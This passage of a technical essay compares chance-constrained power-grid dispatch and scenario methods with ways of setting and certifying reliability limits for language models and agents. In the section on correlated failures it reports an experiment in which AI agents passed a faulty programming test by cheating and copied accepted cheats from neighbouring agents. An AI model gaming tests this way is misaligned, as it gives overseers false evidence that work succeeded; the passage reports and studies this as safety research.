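Such a list is much harder to write for a language model. A wind forecast error is a single number, so an engineer who knows what errors of 11 and 13 MW do to a line also knows roughly what 12 MW does. Prompts have no such order. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens, but the example assistant receives fewer than 4 billion prompts a year. Even the list of kinds of prompt is open-ended, because people keep finding new uses for an assistant.

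Software engineers have long had a milder form of this problem, which they handle with an *operational profile*, a probability distribution over inputs based on how often each occurs in actual use. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) apply the idea by dividing tasks into domains, such as law and coding, and then subdomains, such as coding in Python. They weight the model's performance in each by its share of use. Their method assumes that tasks are independent and that each starts in a fresh session, and they say long conversations and agents need a different approach.

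Each kind of request's share of traffic changes after release. Suppose one kind has a violation rate of 1 in 10,000 and makes up 0.5% of the assistant's traffic. It adds 0.5 violations per million requests, half the limit of 1 per million. If its share grows to 2%, it adds 2 per million, and the assistant breaks the limit although nobody has changed the model. New wind farms also change a grid's forecast errors, but they take years to build and the operator knows they are coming, whereas a new use for an assistant can spread within days.

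Users also adapt to the model. They reword requests it refused and give it harder tasks once it has done well on easy ones. Improving the model therefore changes the distribution of prompts it will receive, and the developer has to estimate the new distribution before anyone has used the new model.

### Different users face different risks

*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026), a research agenda with no new experiments, argues that a claim about reliability should name the users and conditions it covers. The paper starts from ordinary software, where the same input always gives the same result, so each input's risk of failure is either 0 or 1. The failure probability is otherwise the same weighted sum as for the assistant.

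Two people can run identical software and face different risks because their inputs differ. The number of faults is a poor guide to either person's risk. In a study of nine large IBM products, about a third of the known faults each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of use on average. Removing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

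The same arithmetic applies to language models. Zhao cites tests in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. A user whose questions resembled the first set nine times out of ten would get correct answers 87% of the time, and a user with the opposite mix would get them 59% of the time.

An AI assistant can therefore meet its overall limit while exposing some users to far more risk than others. Suppose 1% of requests come from people in a mental-health crisis, for whom the violation rate is 50 per million, and the rate for everyone else is 0.5 per million. The overall rate is just under one per million. But at 20 requests a day for a year, someone in the first group has about a 31% chance of at least one violation, compared with 0.4% for someone in the second. A developer who considers this unacceptable needs a separate chance constraint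 for each group, much as a grid operator sets one for each line.

Zhao illustrates such a claim with a customer-support assistant that handles billing disputes. The claim specifies the customers, the version of the service, the unit (one conversation) and the failures that count, such as materially incorrect advice. The company accepts the assistant only if it has 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 2.5%. In the invented data, the estimate is 1.8% but the upper confidence bound is 2.9%, so the assistant does not pass. The company may have to repeat the assessment if the model or the customers change.

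Zhao compares the demands of this method with those for simpler systems, from coin tosses to self-driving cars, and identifies ten modelling decisions. Zhao groups the remaining research into six tasks, one of which is to estimate each group's operational profile. When the data are too sparse to estimate exact frequencies, Zhao suggests working with a range of plausible profiles. Nobody has tested the whole framework, and Zhao cautions that a low average failure probability does not establish safety, partly because attackers choose their inputs.

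### The objection from high-reliability engineering

A more basic objection is that these methods need knowledge that AI developers will not have. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, an essay by a safety researcher who previously worked at an engineering firm, lists what engineers know when they build something that must work the first time: exactly what it should do and what conditions it will meet, and enough about how it works to predict its test results in numbers. The essay then gives the example of an artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI as capable as a person at all kinds of tasks, that is told to found and run a company as successful as Amazon. Nobody can specify what it should be doing on a given day, because its value lies in doing things that nobody has thought of.

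A chance constraint avoids part of this problem because it requires only a definition of a violation, not a full description of good work. The essay considers this approach but argues that nobody has the necessary understanding even for a rule like "don't break the law". The constraint also needs a distribution of inputs, and the objection is strongest here. In the comments, one reader suggests aiming for high reliability on narrow tasks, such as a 99.99% success rate on certain kinds of hacks. The author compares this to engineering a car for a warm, dry indoor track at under 10 km/h when people will drive it fast in cold rain.

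The developer of an assistant that answers ordinary questions can record the operating conditions instead of imagining them. Drawing logged prompts at random gives a sample from yesterday's prompt distribution, even if nobody can describe that distribution or list the kinds of prompt in it. At 10 million requests a day, a kind of prompt that makes up a millionth of the traffic appears in the log about ten times a day, which is a better record of rare events than most grid operators have.

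But the log has gaps. Zhao mentions sparse data on some groups of tasks, privacy restrictions and selective user feedback. People will have stopped asking for things the old model could not do, and they may start again when a better model arrives. The later turns of a logged conversation are replies to the old model's answers. Attackers waiting for the new model are not in the log. A log from three quiet months has the same weakness as ERCOT's three winters, because it shows little about what people will ask during a war or an epidemic.

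So the objection is weak against limits for familiar uses over the next few weeks, but strong against limits for autonomous agents in new situations. Grid engineers face new situations too, but they can calculate the flows for a configuration the network has never run in, because the physics stays the same. Developers have no comparable theory for predicting how a language model will behave outside its test conditions.

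### Failures that happen together

Knowing the right distribution for each input is not enough to determine how many failures will happen at once. Suppose each of 100 AI agents has a 1% chance of failing on a given day. The agents might fail independently, or they might share a cause, such as a faulty update that reaches all of them. In the shared-cause case, the update makes each agent fail with probability 50% on one day in a hundred, and each fails with probability 0.505% on all other days. Each agent's average chance of failing is still 1% (0.01 × 50% + 0.99 × 0.505% ≈ 1%).

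| | Independent failures | Shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of a day with no failures | 37% | 60% |
| Chance of ten or more failures on the same day | 1 in 13 million | 1 in 100 |

A limit on the average treats these two cases as equal, but they are very different for an operator who can cope with two or three failures but not ten. The agents with a shared cause would also look safer in a short trial. Shared causes are likely, since a developer may run millions of copies of one model with the same weights and system prompt.

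Dependence also weakens test evidence. Zhao warns that 2,000 related responses can contain much less information than 2,000 independent ones. If they come from 100 users with 20 responses each, and two responses to the same user have a correlation of 0.2, they estimate the failure rate about as precisely as 420 independent responses would.

Agents can also influence each other directly. In the experiment behind the figures of 44% and 2%, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, all running the same OpenAI model. The agents worked on a programming problem with a faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking the rules, and each saw the previous round's code from six neighbours. In each network, Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round. Over the three rounds after the first round that followed, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30%. When planted honest agents posted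 warnings about the test, the share reached only 12%.

Cheating became more common everywhere in later rounds, so the difference between 44% and 2% does not by itself prove that agents copied their neighbours. Vaid's smaller experiments give better evidence because they controlled what each agent saw. In those experiments, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. The effect depends heavily on the model and the task. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, even when it could see an accepted cheat, and no agents cheated on the networks' second problem.

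This kind of contagion raises the average number of failures as well as the number that happen simultaneously, unlike the shared cause in the table. A violation rate measured on agents working alone can therefore be far too low for the same agents in a group, so the input distribution has to include what other agents show them. The unit to sample also becomes the group. Vaid's networks contained 3,072 agents but provide only 12 independent observations for estimating how far cheating spreads through a network.

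## Meeting the limit with a probability model: dispatch and control

Once an operator has a limit and a distribution of forecast errors, it must find the cheapest schedule that meets the limit. This is easiest when the errors are normally distributed and the flow responds to them linearly, because the chance constraint then becomes an ordinary inequality with a safety margin.

### The Gaussian case

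The flow on the example line is its forecast plus a random error:

flow = m + σZ

Here m is the forecast flow (80 MW), σ is the standard deviation of the error (10 MW) and Z is a standard normal variable, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The line overloads if m + σZ is greater than its rating L (100 MW). Subtracting m and dividing by σ turns this condition into

Z > (L − m) / σ

The chance of an overload therefore depends only on how many standard deviations fit between the forecast and the rating. Let z be the value that Z exceeds with probability exactly ε, which is 1.645 for 5% and 2.326 for 1%. The overload probability is at most ε if (L − m)/σ is at least z, and only then. Rearranged, the chance constraint is

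m + zσ ≤ L

At ε = 5%, the left side is 80 + 16.4 = 96.4 MW, so the schedule passes. At ε = 1%, it is 80 + 23.3 = 103.3 MW, so the schedule fails, and the operator has to lower either the forecast flow or σ.

Under a normal curve, the margin grows slowly as the limit tightens. A limit of one in a million needs a z of 4.75, about twice the value for 1%, although the limit is 10,000 times stricter. Under the heavy-tailed curve used earlier, Student's t with three degrees of freedom, the same limit would need a margin of about 60 standard deviations.

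Geng and Xie write that this might be the only chance-constrained problem that is easy to solve. The general problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also solve a huge class of problems that have no known fast method. Computing even one schedule's violation probability can require integrating over many uncertain quantities at once. The set of acceptable schedules can also have dents or be split into separate pieces, so a solver that improves a schedule step by step may get stuck far from the best one. Neither difficulty arises for a single linear constraint with normal errors, as long as ε is at most one half.

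### Dispatch on a whole network

On a real grid, changing one generator's output changes the flow on many lines. Bienstock and colleagues keep these effects linear with the *DC approximation*, a simplified model of alternating-current power flow. It holds voltage magnitudes constant, ignores losses and assumes that the phase angle (the timing of the voltage within each cycle) differs only slightly between neighbouring points. The flow on a line is then proportional to the difference in phase angle between its ends.

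The model also needs a *response policy*, a rule for how generators react when the wind departs from its forecast. If total wind output is Ω above forecast, generator i reduces its output by a fixed share αᵢ of the excess:

actual outputᵢ = scheduled outputᵢ − αᵢ × Ω

The shares add up to 1, so supply still matches demand. Automatic controls already work roughly like this, but engineers usually set the shares far in advance. Bienstock and colleagues optimize the shares together with the scheduled outputs.

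The shares affect σ. Suppose the example line is the only link between a city and a region with a wind farm, whose forecast error has a standard deviation of 20 MW. One generator is near the farm and another is in the city. If each absorbs half of the error, half of any surplus crosses the line, and σ is 10 MW. If the generator near the farm absorbs 70%, only 30% crosses the line, and σ falls to 6 MW. The 1% margin is then 14 MW, so the schedule that failed at 103.3 MW passes at 94 MW with the same forecast flow. But the generator near the farm has to vary its output more, which may be expensive.

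With many wind farms whose errors are independent, the variance of the flow on a line is

σ² = Σ (sₖ × σₖ)², summed over all farms k

where σₖ is the standard deviation of farm k's error and sₖ is the extra flow on the line for each extra megawatt from that farm, after the generators have responded. Each sₖ is a linear function of the shares. The constraint m + zσ ≤ L is therefore a linear expression plus z times the length of a vector, which mathematicians call a second-order cone constraint. A problem built from such constraints and a suitable cost function is a *cone program*. Its set of acceptable solutions has no dents or gaps, so a solver can find the cheapest schedule and prove that nothing cheaper exists. The generators need chance constraints too, since a large enough wind error would demand more from them than they can produce.

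Commercial solvers still had trouble with large grids. One ran for almost an hour on a 3,514-line model of the Polish grid without finding an acceptable schedule. Bienstock and colleagues therefore wrote an algorithm that first solves the problem without the cone constraints. It then finds the omitted constraint that the solution violates most, adds a linear inequality that rules the solution out, and solves again. On a Polish model of the same size, the algorithm took 25 rounds and 30 seconds, because only a few lines were close to their limits.

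### Costs and accuracy

In another test on the Polish grid, with wind at 20% of supply, ordinary dispatch left two lines overloaded half the time and one more line overloaded a third of the time. The chance-constrained schedule cut the highest overload probability by a factor of 200 and raised the cost by less than 1%.

The savings look much larger in a test on a 39-bus grid model (a bus is a point where lines, generators or customers connect). A chance-constrained schedule with 30% wind cost 264,000. Ordinary dispatch had to cut wind to 5% to relieve the lines, and it cost 1,275,020. But Bienstock and colleagues call this comparison crude, and they assume wind is free, so the difference mostly reflects the cost of the fuel that wind replaces. In a related test on the same grid, no schedule with more than 30% wind could meet a 2% limit on every line. Using more wind would have required new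 equipment.

They also checked what happens if the errors don't follow a normal distribution. They designed a schedule for the Bonneville grid with a 2.27% limit on each line's overload probability, then simulated it with other error distributions. The highest overload probability on any line ranged from 1.3% to 4.6%, with the 4.6% coming from a strongly lopsided distribution. Two heavy-tailed distributions produced lower overload probabilities than the normal one, which is reassuring for a limit near 2% but not for a limit of one in a million. Errors in the forecast itself had a larger effect, raising the overload probability to as much as 15% when average wind output differed from the forecast by 25%.

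More recently, *Chance-Constrained DC Optimal Power Flow Using Constraint-Informed Statistical Estimation* (Yi, Maldonado and Subramanyam, 2025) fits the distribution more carefully with Gaussian mixtures, weighted sums of several normal curves that can approximate almost any shape. It fits a separate two-dimensional mixture for each line, because the flow on a line depends on just two numbers, the total wind error and a weighted sum of the farms' errors. The usual procedure fits one mixture to the errors of all wind farms together, which takes a great deal of data.

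They set ε at 5% and measured how often the worst constraint failed on data not used for fitting. With normal errors, it failed less than 5% of the time. With errors from a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no standard deviation, it failed about 20% of the time under the usual method and slightly under 10% under the new one. The new method did worse than that on real wind data from the Nord Pool power market, though it again beat the usual one. The Nord Pool test had only 288 quarter-hours of data, so chance alone could push the worst of many constraints somewhat above 5%. But the Cauchy test had 2,000 samples and also missed the target. So even on a grid with known physics, a good 2025 method can fail about twice as often as permitted when the errors are far from normal.

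### Joint limits, nonlinear flows and tuning

The Gaussian formula covers one constraint at a time. For a joint limit, the union bound is often too conservative, because all generators respond to the same total wind error and so approach their limits together.

Individual limits can also conflict. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Chance Constrained Optimal Power Flow*, note that engineers usually set the required probabilities by rules of thumb, and ask how high they could be set on a given grid. On a small test grid, raising the required probability for one line lowered the highest achievable probability for another. If an operator sets each line's required probability separately, there may be no schedule that meets them all.

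Hou and Roald (2020), in *Chance Constraint Tuning for Optimal Power Flow*, handle joint limits by tuning z. A computer solves the simple Gaussian problem with a trial value of z, simulates the resulting schedule on 10,000 sampled errors, and counts the samples with a violation. It raises z if there are more than the limit allows and lowers it if there are fewer. Each round halves the range of values still to search.

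In a test on a 24-bus grid with normal errors and a 5% limit on each constraint, tuning found a z of 1.67, close to the theoretical 1.645. But at least one constraint failed in 16% of cases. Tuning for a 5% limit on the chance of any constraint failing raised z to 2.21 and increased the cost by only 0.6%. Splitting the 5% equally among a hundred constraints would have required a z of 3.29. Tuning also worked with non-normal errors, where the schedule violated at least one constraint in 5.01% of 100,000 fresh samples.

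Tuning uses the same 10,000 samples in every round, so the final schedule may fit those samples better than future errors. *Tuning-Based Algorithms for Chance-Constrained Optimization in Power Systems Applications* (Hou, 2023) adds a separate verification step that gives a probabilistic guarantee.

Nonlinear power flow is harder to handle because, in the full alternating-current equations, power depends on products of voltages. Normally distributed wind errors therefore no longer produce normally distributed flows, and the problem loses its convenient mathematical form. Hou and Roald's search relies on larger margins leading to fewer violations, and they warn that this may no longer hold. Hou still applied tuning to a local distribution network with rooftop solar panels. One shared tuning parameter was enough to meet individual limits there, but a joint limit required separate margins for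 different constraints.

Bienstock and colleagues suggest updating the linear approximation as often as conditions require. That would improve the estimates of line flows, but it would not have revealed the danger in Spain in 2025, when voltages rose out of control, because the approximation holds every voltage constant.

### Planning again at every step

Dispatch fixes a schedule for fifteen minutes to an hour. Control engineers often use *model predictive control* instead, in which a computer plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first step, measures the result and plans again. The stochastic version applies a chance constraint at each future step k by tightening the limit:

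planned flow at step k ≤ L − z × σₖ

Suppose the flow on the example line shifts randomly every five minutes, with a standard deviation of 5 MW, and the shifts add up. After an hour without correction, σ is 5 × √12, or 17.3 MW. At ε = 5% the margin is then 28.5 MW, and the planned flow can be at most 71.5 MW. If the plan instead includes a feedback rule that removes half of any deviation at each step, the errors stop accumulating:

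next deviation = 0.5 × current deviation + new shift

σ then never exceeds 5.8 MW, however far ahead the plan looks. The margin shrinks to 9.5 MW, and the line can carry a planned flow of 90.5 MW. Stronger feedback would reduce σ a little more, but it would also make the generators move faster, and they have limits of their own. The 5% applies to each step separately, so the chance of at least one overload in the hour can be much higher.

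With replanning, the system may reach a state from which no plan meets the constraints. Engineers rule this out by proving *recursive feasibility*, which means that if an acceptable plan exists now, one will exist at the next step too. The usual proof requires every plan to end in a safe set, made up of states from which a simple backup controller can keep the system within its limits indefinitely. At the next step, the controller can always fall back on the rest of the old plan, followed by one step of the backup controller.

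This argument works only if the latest disturbance was no larger than the margins allowed for. Normally distributed errors have no maximum, so a large enough gust can exceed any margin. Some designers therefore assume a largest possible disturbance and ensure that an acceptable plan remains after any disturbance up to that size. Others let the controller plan from the state it had predicted if the measured state leaves no acceptable plan. The probability calculated before the gust can then still hold on average over all possible gusts, but it no longer describes the system's current danger.

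### What operators use in practice

All the dispatch results above come from simulations on test grids, but operators do use chance constraints for reserves. Hou and Roald cite the Swiss reserve market as an example, and Denmark's market rules include a violation probability.

Energinet, the Danish grid operator, buys reserves in advance. A gas plant's owner can promise a fixed amount, but the manager of a wind farm or a fleet of electric cars cannot be sure how much will be available the next day. Energinet's *Prequalification of units and aggregated portfolios* lets such providers offer up to the 10th percentile of a probabilistic forecast, the amount that should be fully available 90% of the time. If a wind farm's forecast is normal, with a mean of 50 MW and a standard deviation of 10 MW, the Gaussian formula with ε at 10% gives a maximum offer of 50 − 1.28 × 10 = 37.2 MW. For the same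 mean, a more uncertain forecast means a smaller offer. In an example presented by Jachenau, a group of wind turbines could offer about 60% of its capacity for an hour around midday.

To qualify, a provider normally submits three months of forecasts and measurements, and the forecast amount must have been available at least 90% of the time. According to *Bidding in Ancillary Service Markets* (2024), Energinet then keeps checking availability, even when it doesn't need the reserve, and counts any shortfall, however small, as a failure. A provider that falls short more than 10% of the time has to leave the market and qualify again.

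Other markets put more of this risk on providers. *Aggregator of Electric Vehicles Bidding in Nordic FCR-D Markets* (2024) gives the example of secondary auctions, in which providers that doubt they can deliver pass their obligations to others. Energinet instead accepts some of the risk so that more providers can take part.

The Danish rule requires a probability but no particular method, so a provider can comply using only a good forecast. Researchers have also built optimization models based on the rule. *Leveraging P90 Requirement* (Gade, Bindner and Kazempour, 2024) presents a model that helps a company managing electric cars decide how much to offer when the distribution of charging demand changes over time. *On the Concept of an Optimal Portfolio of Uncertain Flexible Loads* (2026) formulates the rule as a joint chance constraint for a portfolio of flexible loads.

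The rule limits how often each provider falls short but not how many fall short together. This is a gap because wind farms in the same region will tend to fall short in the same calm hours. Gade and colleagues propose a way for the operator to adjust the 90% figure to get as much reserve as possible with the least expected shortfall.

### What a language model lacks

All these methods depend on a usable model of how a disturbance leads to a violation. In the two-generator example, each extra megawatt of wind adds 0.3 MW to the flow on the line, for small and large errors. No such coefficient exists for prompts. Nobody could have calculated from the change in wording that paraphrasing one request would raise its query risk to 28%.

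The margin a language model needs is also unknown. If a developer had a judge score each response for harm, fit a normal curve to the scores and required the mean plus 4.75 standard deviations to stay below a threshold, the right multiplier could instead be 60, because there is no reason to expect the scores to follow a normal curve that far out. And there is no formula for how a change in training or instructions would alter the mean and standard deviation, so an optimizer could not search for the best safe design.

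Model predictive control has a closer parallel in AI agents, which work in steps and can be stopped between them. Stopping isn't always a safe backup controller, because an agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's patient records may leave them unusable. To show recursive feasibility, a developer would have to know at every step that the agent could still safely finish or undo the task.

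Tuning carries over best, because it needs only an adjustable setting, such as the strictness of a filter, and a way to count violations. If a filter blocks every response that scores above a threshold, lowering the threshold never lets more harmful responses through, at least for a fixed set of responses. Counting violations is harder, because they are so rare. At a 1% limit, Hou and Roald's 10,000 samples contain about 100 violations. At the assistant's limit of one in a million, a developer would need 100 million judged responses, or ten days of traffic, to count as many. And if the filter gives some harmful responses the same low scores as ordinary ones, no threshold can stop them without also blocking most of the assistant's useful answers.

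## Meeting the limit from samples: the scenario approach

The Gaussian formula needs a probability model of the forecast errors, and its guarantee is only as good as that model. The *scenario approach* uses a random sample instead. An engineer draws N scenarios, such as N past forecast errors, and finds the cheapest design that satisfies the constraint in all of them:

minimize cost(x) subject to g(x, ξ₁) ≤ 0, g(x, ξ₂) ≤ 0, …, g(x, ξ_N) ≤ 0

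A theorem then limits how often the design will fail on new errors.

Suppose the operator wants the highest forecast flow on the example line with at most a 5% chance of an overload. The operator samples 270 past errors and subtracts the largest from the 100 MW rating. The chance of an overload can exceed 5% only if all 270 samples missed the worst 5% of errors, which has a probability of 0.95²⁷⁰, or about one in a million. The operator can therefore be 99.9999% confident of meeting the limit without knowing the shape of the error distribution.

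But this gives up some capacity. If the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 10 MW, the largest of 270 is typically about 28 MW, which leaves room for a forecast flow of 72 MW. An operator who knew the distribution could allow 83.6 MW.

### Support scenarios and sample sizes

A schedule for a whole grid has many decision variables. The number of scenarios it needs grows with the number of variables, d, because each variable can add a *support scenario*, one whose removal would change the solution. The line has one decision variable and one support scenario, the largest error. With two decision variables, each scenario is like a straight fence on a map, with the acceptable designs on one side. The cheapest acceptable design is normally in a corner where two fences meet, and removing any other fence doesn't move it. In general, there are at most d support scenarios if the problem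 is *convex*, which requires, among other things, that any blend of two acceptable designs is also acceptable.

Now suppose the engineer draws N + 1 scenarios and sets one aside at random. The design based on the other N can fail on that scenario only if it is a support scenario of the full set. At most d of the N + 1 are, so the violation probability is at most d/(N + 1) on average. Calafiore and Campi's 2005 theorem gives a guarantee with a stated confidence. The violation probability is at most ε, with confidence 1 − β, if

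N ≥ d/(εβ) − 1

For ε = 5%, β = one in a million and d = 10, this requires 200 million scenarios. Campi and Garatti later proved a much sharper result. If V is the design's violation probability, then

P(V > ε) ≤ Σ C(N, i) × εⁱ × (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to d − 1

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from N. The right-hand side is the chance of fewer than d successes in N independent trials that each succeed with probability ε. With d = 1 it is (1 − ε)ᴺ, the formula used for the line. The two sides are equal when the problem always has exactly d support scenarios, so no better bound can hold for every convex problem with d variables.

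The theorem assumes that the scenarios are independent draws from one fixed distribution, that the problem is convex, and that it has a single best solution. Independence is hard to get from a wind record because a three-day storm contributes 72 similar hourly errors.

Geng and Xie give a simpler condition, which is sufficient but asks for more scenarios than necessary:

N ≥ (2/ε) × (ln(1/β) + d)

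In the same example, 2/ε is 40 and ln(1/β) is 13.8, so N must be at least 40 × 23.8, or 953 after rounding up. With the exact sum, 643 scenarios are enough. Higher confidence requires few extra scenarios because β appears inside a logarithm. Making β a thousand times smaller adds only 276 scenarios to the 953, but halving ε doubles the number.

### Discarding scenarios and judging afterwards

Requiring the design to satisfy every scenario has an odd effect: more data makes the design more cautious. The largest of 1,000 normal errors is typically 32 MW, which lowers the example line's forecast flow to 68 MW. Engineers can avoid this by discarding some of the worst scenarios and accounting for it in the theorem. If the final design violates all R discarded scenarios, then

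P(V > ε) ≤ C(R + d − 1, R) × Σ C(N, i) × εⁱ × (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to R + d − 1

For the line, with ε at 5% and β at one in a million, the typical results are as follows.

| Information used | Scenarios discarded | Highest forecast flow |
|---|---|---|
| 270 scenarios | 0 | 72 MW |
| 1,000 scenarios | 0 | 68 MW |
| 1,000 scenarios | 20 | 80 MW |
| 10,000 scenarios | About 400 | 82.5 MW |
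| The exact distribution | Not applicable | 83.6 MW |

Discarding scenarios requires more extra samples when there are many decision variables. *Sieving out Unnecessary Constraints in Scenario Optimization* (Picallo and Dörfler, 2019) gives an example with 30 variables, in which meeting a 5% limit with 99.9% confidence takes 923 scenarios if the engineer keeps them all and 1,535 if five are discarded.

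Another way to reduce the caution is to count the support scenarios after solving. Most grid problems have far fewer than d. Zhang and Xie (2024), in *Accelerating Chance-constrained SCED via Scenario Compression*, cite a dispatch problem with 864 decision variables and only three to five support scenarios. The simple formula would ask for about 35,000 scenarios at ε = 5%, or four years of hourly errors. The engineer can't just replace 864 with 5, because the number of support scenarios depends on the sample. Campi and Garatti's "wait-and-judge" theorem allows for this. If the solution has k support scenarios, the certified violation probability is the ε that solves

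(β/(N + 1)) × Σ C(m, k) × (1 − ε)ᵐ⁻ᵏ = C(N, k) × (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, with the sum over m from k to N

Zhang and Xie applied a later version of this theorem to a synthetic 2,000-bus model of the Texas grid, with 500 scenarios taken from ERCOT's forecast errors in similar weather. Only two were support scenarios, so the theorem bounds the violation probability at 3.0% with 99.9% confidence. On a smaller grid, the number of support scenarios rose when they reduced line capacity, because more lines were then close to their limits.

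Computing time also matters, because an operator typically has five minutes to find a schedule. The Texas problem took 48 seconds to set up and 137 seconds to solve. Zhang and Xie cut the solving time to 17 seconds by keeping only the 63 outermost scenarios. The solution didn't change, because flows respond linearly to the errors, so a scenario surrounded by others is never the worst one for any line.

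If the limit is 5% and the certificate is 3%, the schedule is more expensive than it has to be. Picallo and Dörfler use up the difference by discarding scenarios after counting the support scenarios. They tested this on a problem where the design must stay inside a sphere of random radius. The largest safe distance from the centre was 1.35. The basic method with 923 scenarios gave an average of −0.21, which means no acceptable design, and their method gave 0.49. This is a clear improvement, but well short of what was achievable with the distribution known.

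### How the methods compare on a grid

In their second survey, Geng and Xie compared eight methods on a 3-bus and a 24-bus grid. Two were forms of the scenario approach, one with the guarantee calculated before solving and the other after. A third, *sample average approximation*, lets the design fail in a fixed share of the scenarios, and the solver chooses which. Four were robust methods, which protect against every error in a chosen set, and the last limited the average size of the worst violations. On the larger grid, Geng and Xie gave each method 2,048 samples and checked its schedules on 10,000 new samples.

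All eight methods stayed within the permitted violation probability. Sample average approximation and the method based on the worst violations were less conservative than the rest. The robust methods were typically 10 to 100 times more conservative than the others, and with one error distribution three of them produced schedules with no violations in the test samples. Geng and Xie warn that the method based on the worst violations is not always safe when it works from data and ε is around 1% or smaller.

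The comparison tests all the methods under favorable conditions, because the uncertain quantities on the larger grid were independent customer loads. It shows how much capacity each method wastes when its assumptions hold, but not how well each would work in a storm that affects everything at once.

The scenario approach is also harder to apply when an operator must decide which power stations to switch on. A station can't be half on, so a blend of two acceptable schedules may be impossible, and the problem is no longer convex. The number of support scenarios then has no general upper limit. Geng and Xie note that the guarantees calculated after a solution is found have been extended to such problems.

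### Eight billion decision variables

A language model with 8 billion parameters has 8 billion decision variables if the developer trains all of them. For ε = 1% and β = one in a million, the simple formula gives

N ≥ (2/0.01) × (13.8 + 8,000,000,000) ≈ 1.6 trillion scenarios

At 10 million requests a day, the example assistant would take about 440 years to receive that many. Even then, the theorem would not apply, because neural-network training is not convex. For example, averaging the weights of two good models can produce a useless one.

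However, the theorem limits only the complexity of the thing being designed, not that of the system around it. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025) use this in *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* to certify systems whose workings they do not know. They fit a *barrier certificate*, a function of the system's state that gives evidence the system will stay within safe limits at its next step. The scenario bound then requires convexity only in the function's parameters. They also offer a version without the convexity requirement, but it typically needs more samples.

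### Certifying a threshold

A developer can similarly certify one adjustable setting without changing the model. The filter from the earlier example blocks responses with a harm score at or above a threshold. Choosing that threshold is a problem with one decision variable, like choosing the flow on the example line, and the developer can solve it by sorting and counting.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a general method. The developer collects n responses to typical requests, has a judge label them, and chooses the loosest threshold for which

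(harmful responses let through + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

Suppose 40 of 999 responses are harmful and ε is 1%. At most nine harmful responses may pass, because (9 + 1)/1,000 is exactly 1%. The developer sorts the 40 by harm score and sets the threshold at the tenth-lowest score, which blocks 31 of them and lets nine through.

The next response is guaranteed to have at most a 1% chance of being harmful and getting through. This guarantee requires the 1,000 responses, including the next one, to be *exchangeable*, meaning that they are equally likely to arrive in any order. The extra 1 in the formula allows for the worst case, in which the next response is harmful and gets through. Even then, only ten of the 1,000 are harmful and get through, and the next response is equally likely to be any of the 1,000. The method also works for losses other than 0 or 1, as long as they have a maximum and never rise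 when the setting becomes stricter.

This 1% is an average over all the calibration samples the developer might have drawn. In the example, there is about a 46% chance that the chosen threshold has a true violation probability above 1%. Angelopoulos and colleagues found the same kind of variation when they set a model that outlines polyps in images of the gut to miss at most 10% of the polyp area. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, it missed 9.87% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so it must have missed more than 10% in many splits.

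A developer who wants a confidence error β as well can use the method from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*. It has three steps:

1. List the candidate settings, and for each one assume that its violation probability is above ε.
2. Calculate a *p-value* for each setting, which limits the chance of seeing so few violations in the calibration data if that assumption were true.
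3. Accept the settings with small enough p-values, using a rule that keeps the chance of accepting any bad setting below β.

One such rule tests the thresholds in a fixed order, from strictest to loosest, and stops at the first failure. With 999 responses, ε = 1% and β = 5%, a threshold that lets four harmful responses through has a p-value of 2.9% and passes. One that lets five through has a p-value of 6.7% and fails. For 95% confidence, the developer can therefore allow at most four harmful responses instead of nine. Without a fixed order, the developer could divide β equally among 20 candidate thresholds, but then a threshold could let through at most one harmful response and still pass.

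Learn then Test can handle several settings at once. It can also handle losses that sometimes rise as a setting becomes stricter. For example, the share of wrong answers among the questions a model chooses to answer rises if a stricter setting makes the model refuse questions it would have answered correctly. Ordinary conformal risk control can fail badly on such losses, although *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends it to them.

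### Thresholds for language models and agents

Researchers have applied both methods to language models. *CORA* (2026) lets a phone-operating agent carry out a proposed action only if the action's estimated risk is below a threshold. The paper states that with a 1% limit, at most 1% of autonomous actions are harmful on average. This is slightly too strong, because the formula limits harmful executed actions as a share of all *proposed* actions. If the agent carries out only half of its proposals, up to 2% of the actions it takes could be harmful. *Trusted Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) has a similar mismatch. It claims to limit errors among answered questions, but the loss it calibrates counts errors among all questions.

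Trying many thresholds also weakens the guarantee. *IntroConformal* (2026) filters false claims out of a model's descriptions of images. It tested each threshold separately at a 10% limit, but could guarantee only a 17% limit for all the thresholds together.

Some limits are impossible to meet without many refusals. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, considers models that extract data or answer questions in a set format. If the model is wrong with probability μ and the limit on errors among its answers is ε, it must refuse at least

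(μ − ε) / (1 − ε)

of its inputs. A model that is wrong 20% of the time would have to refuse at least 15.8% of inputs to meet a 5% limit, even if the filter ranked its answers perfectly. Kotte also found that informal rules for when to refuse broke the user's limit in 7.5% to 12.5% of the settings tested.

These methods suit limits of around 1% much better than one in a million. For one in a million, conformal risk control needs at least 999,999 labelled responses, and at that minimum, no harmful response among them may get through. As with the certificate for a judge, the labels must be correct and the mix of prompts must stay the same. Where these conditions hold, this part of the scenario approach transfers best, because it doesn't require convexity or depend on the model's parameter count of 8 billion.

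### Certifying a trained model by compression

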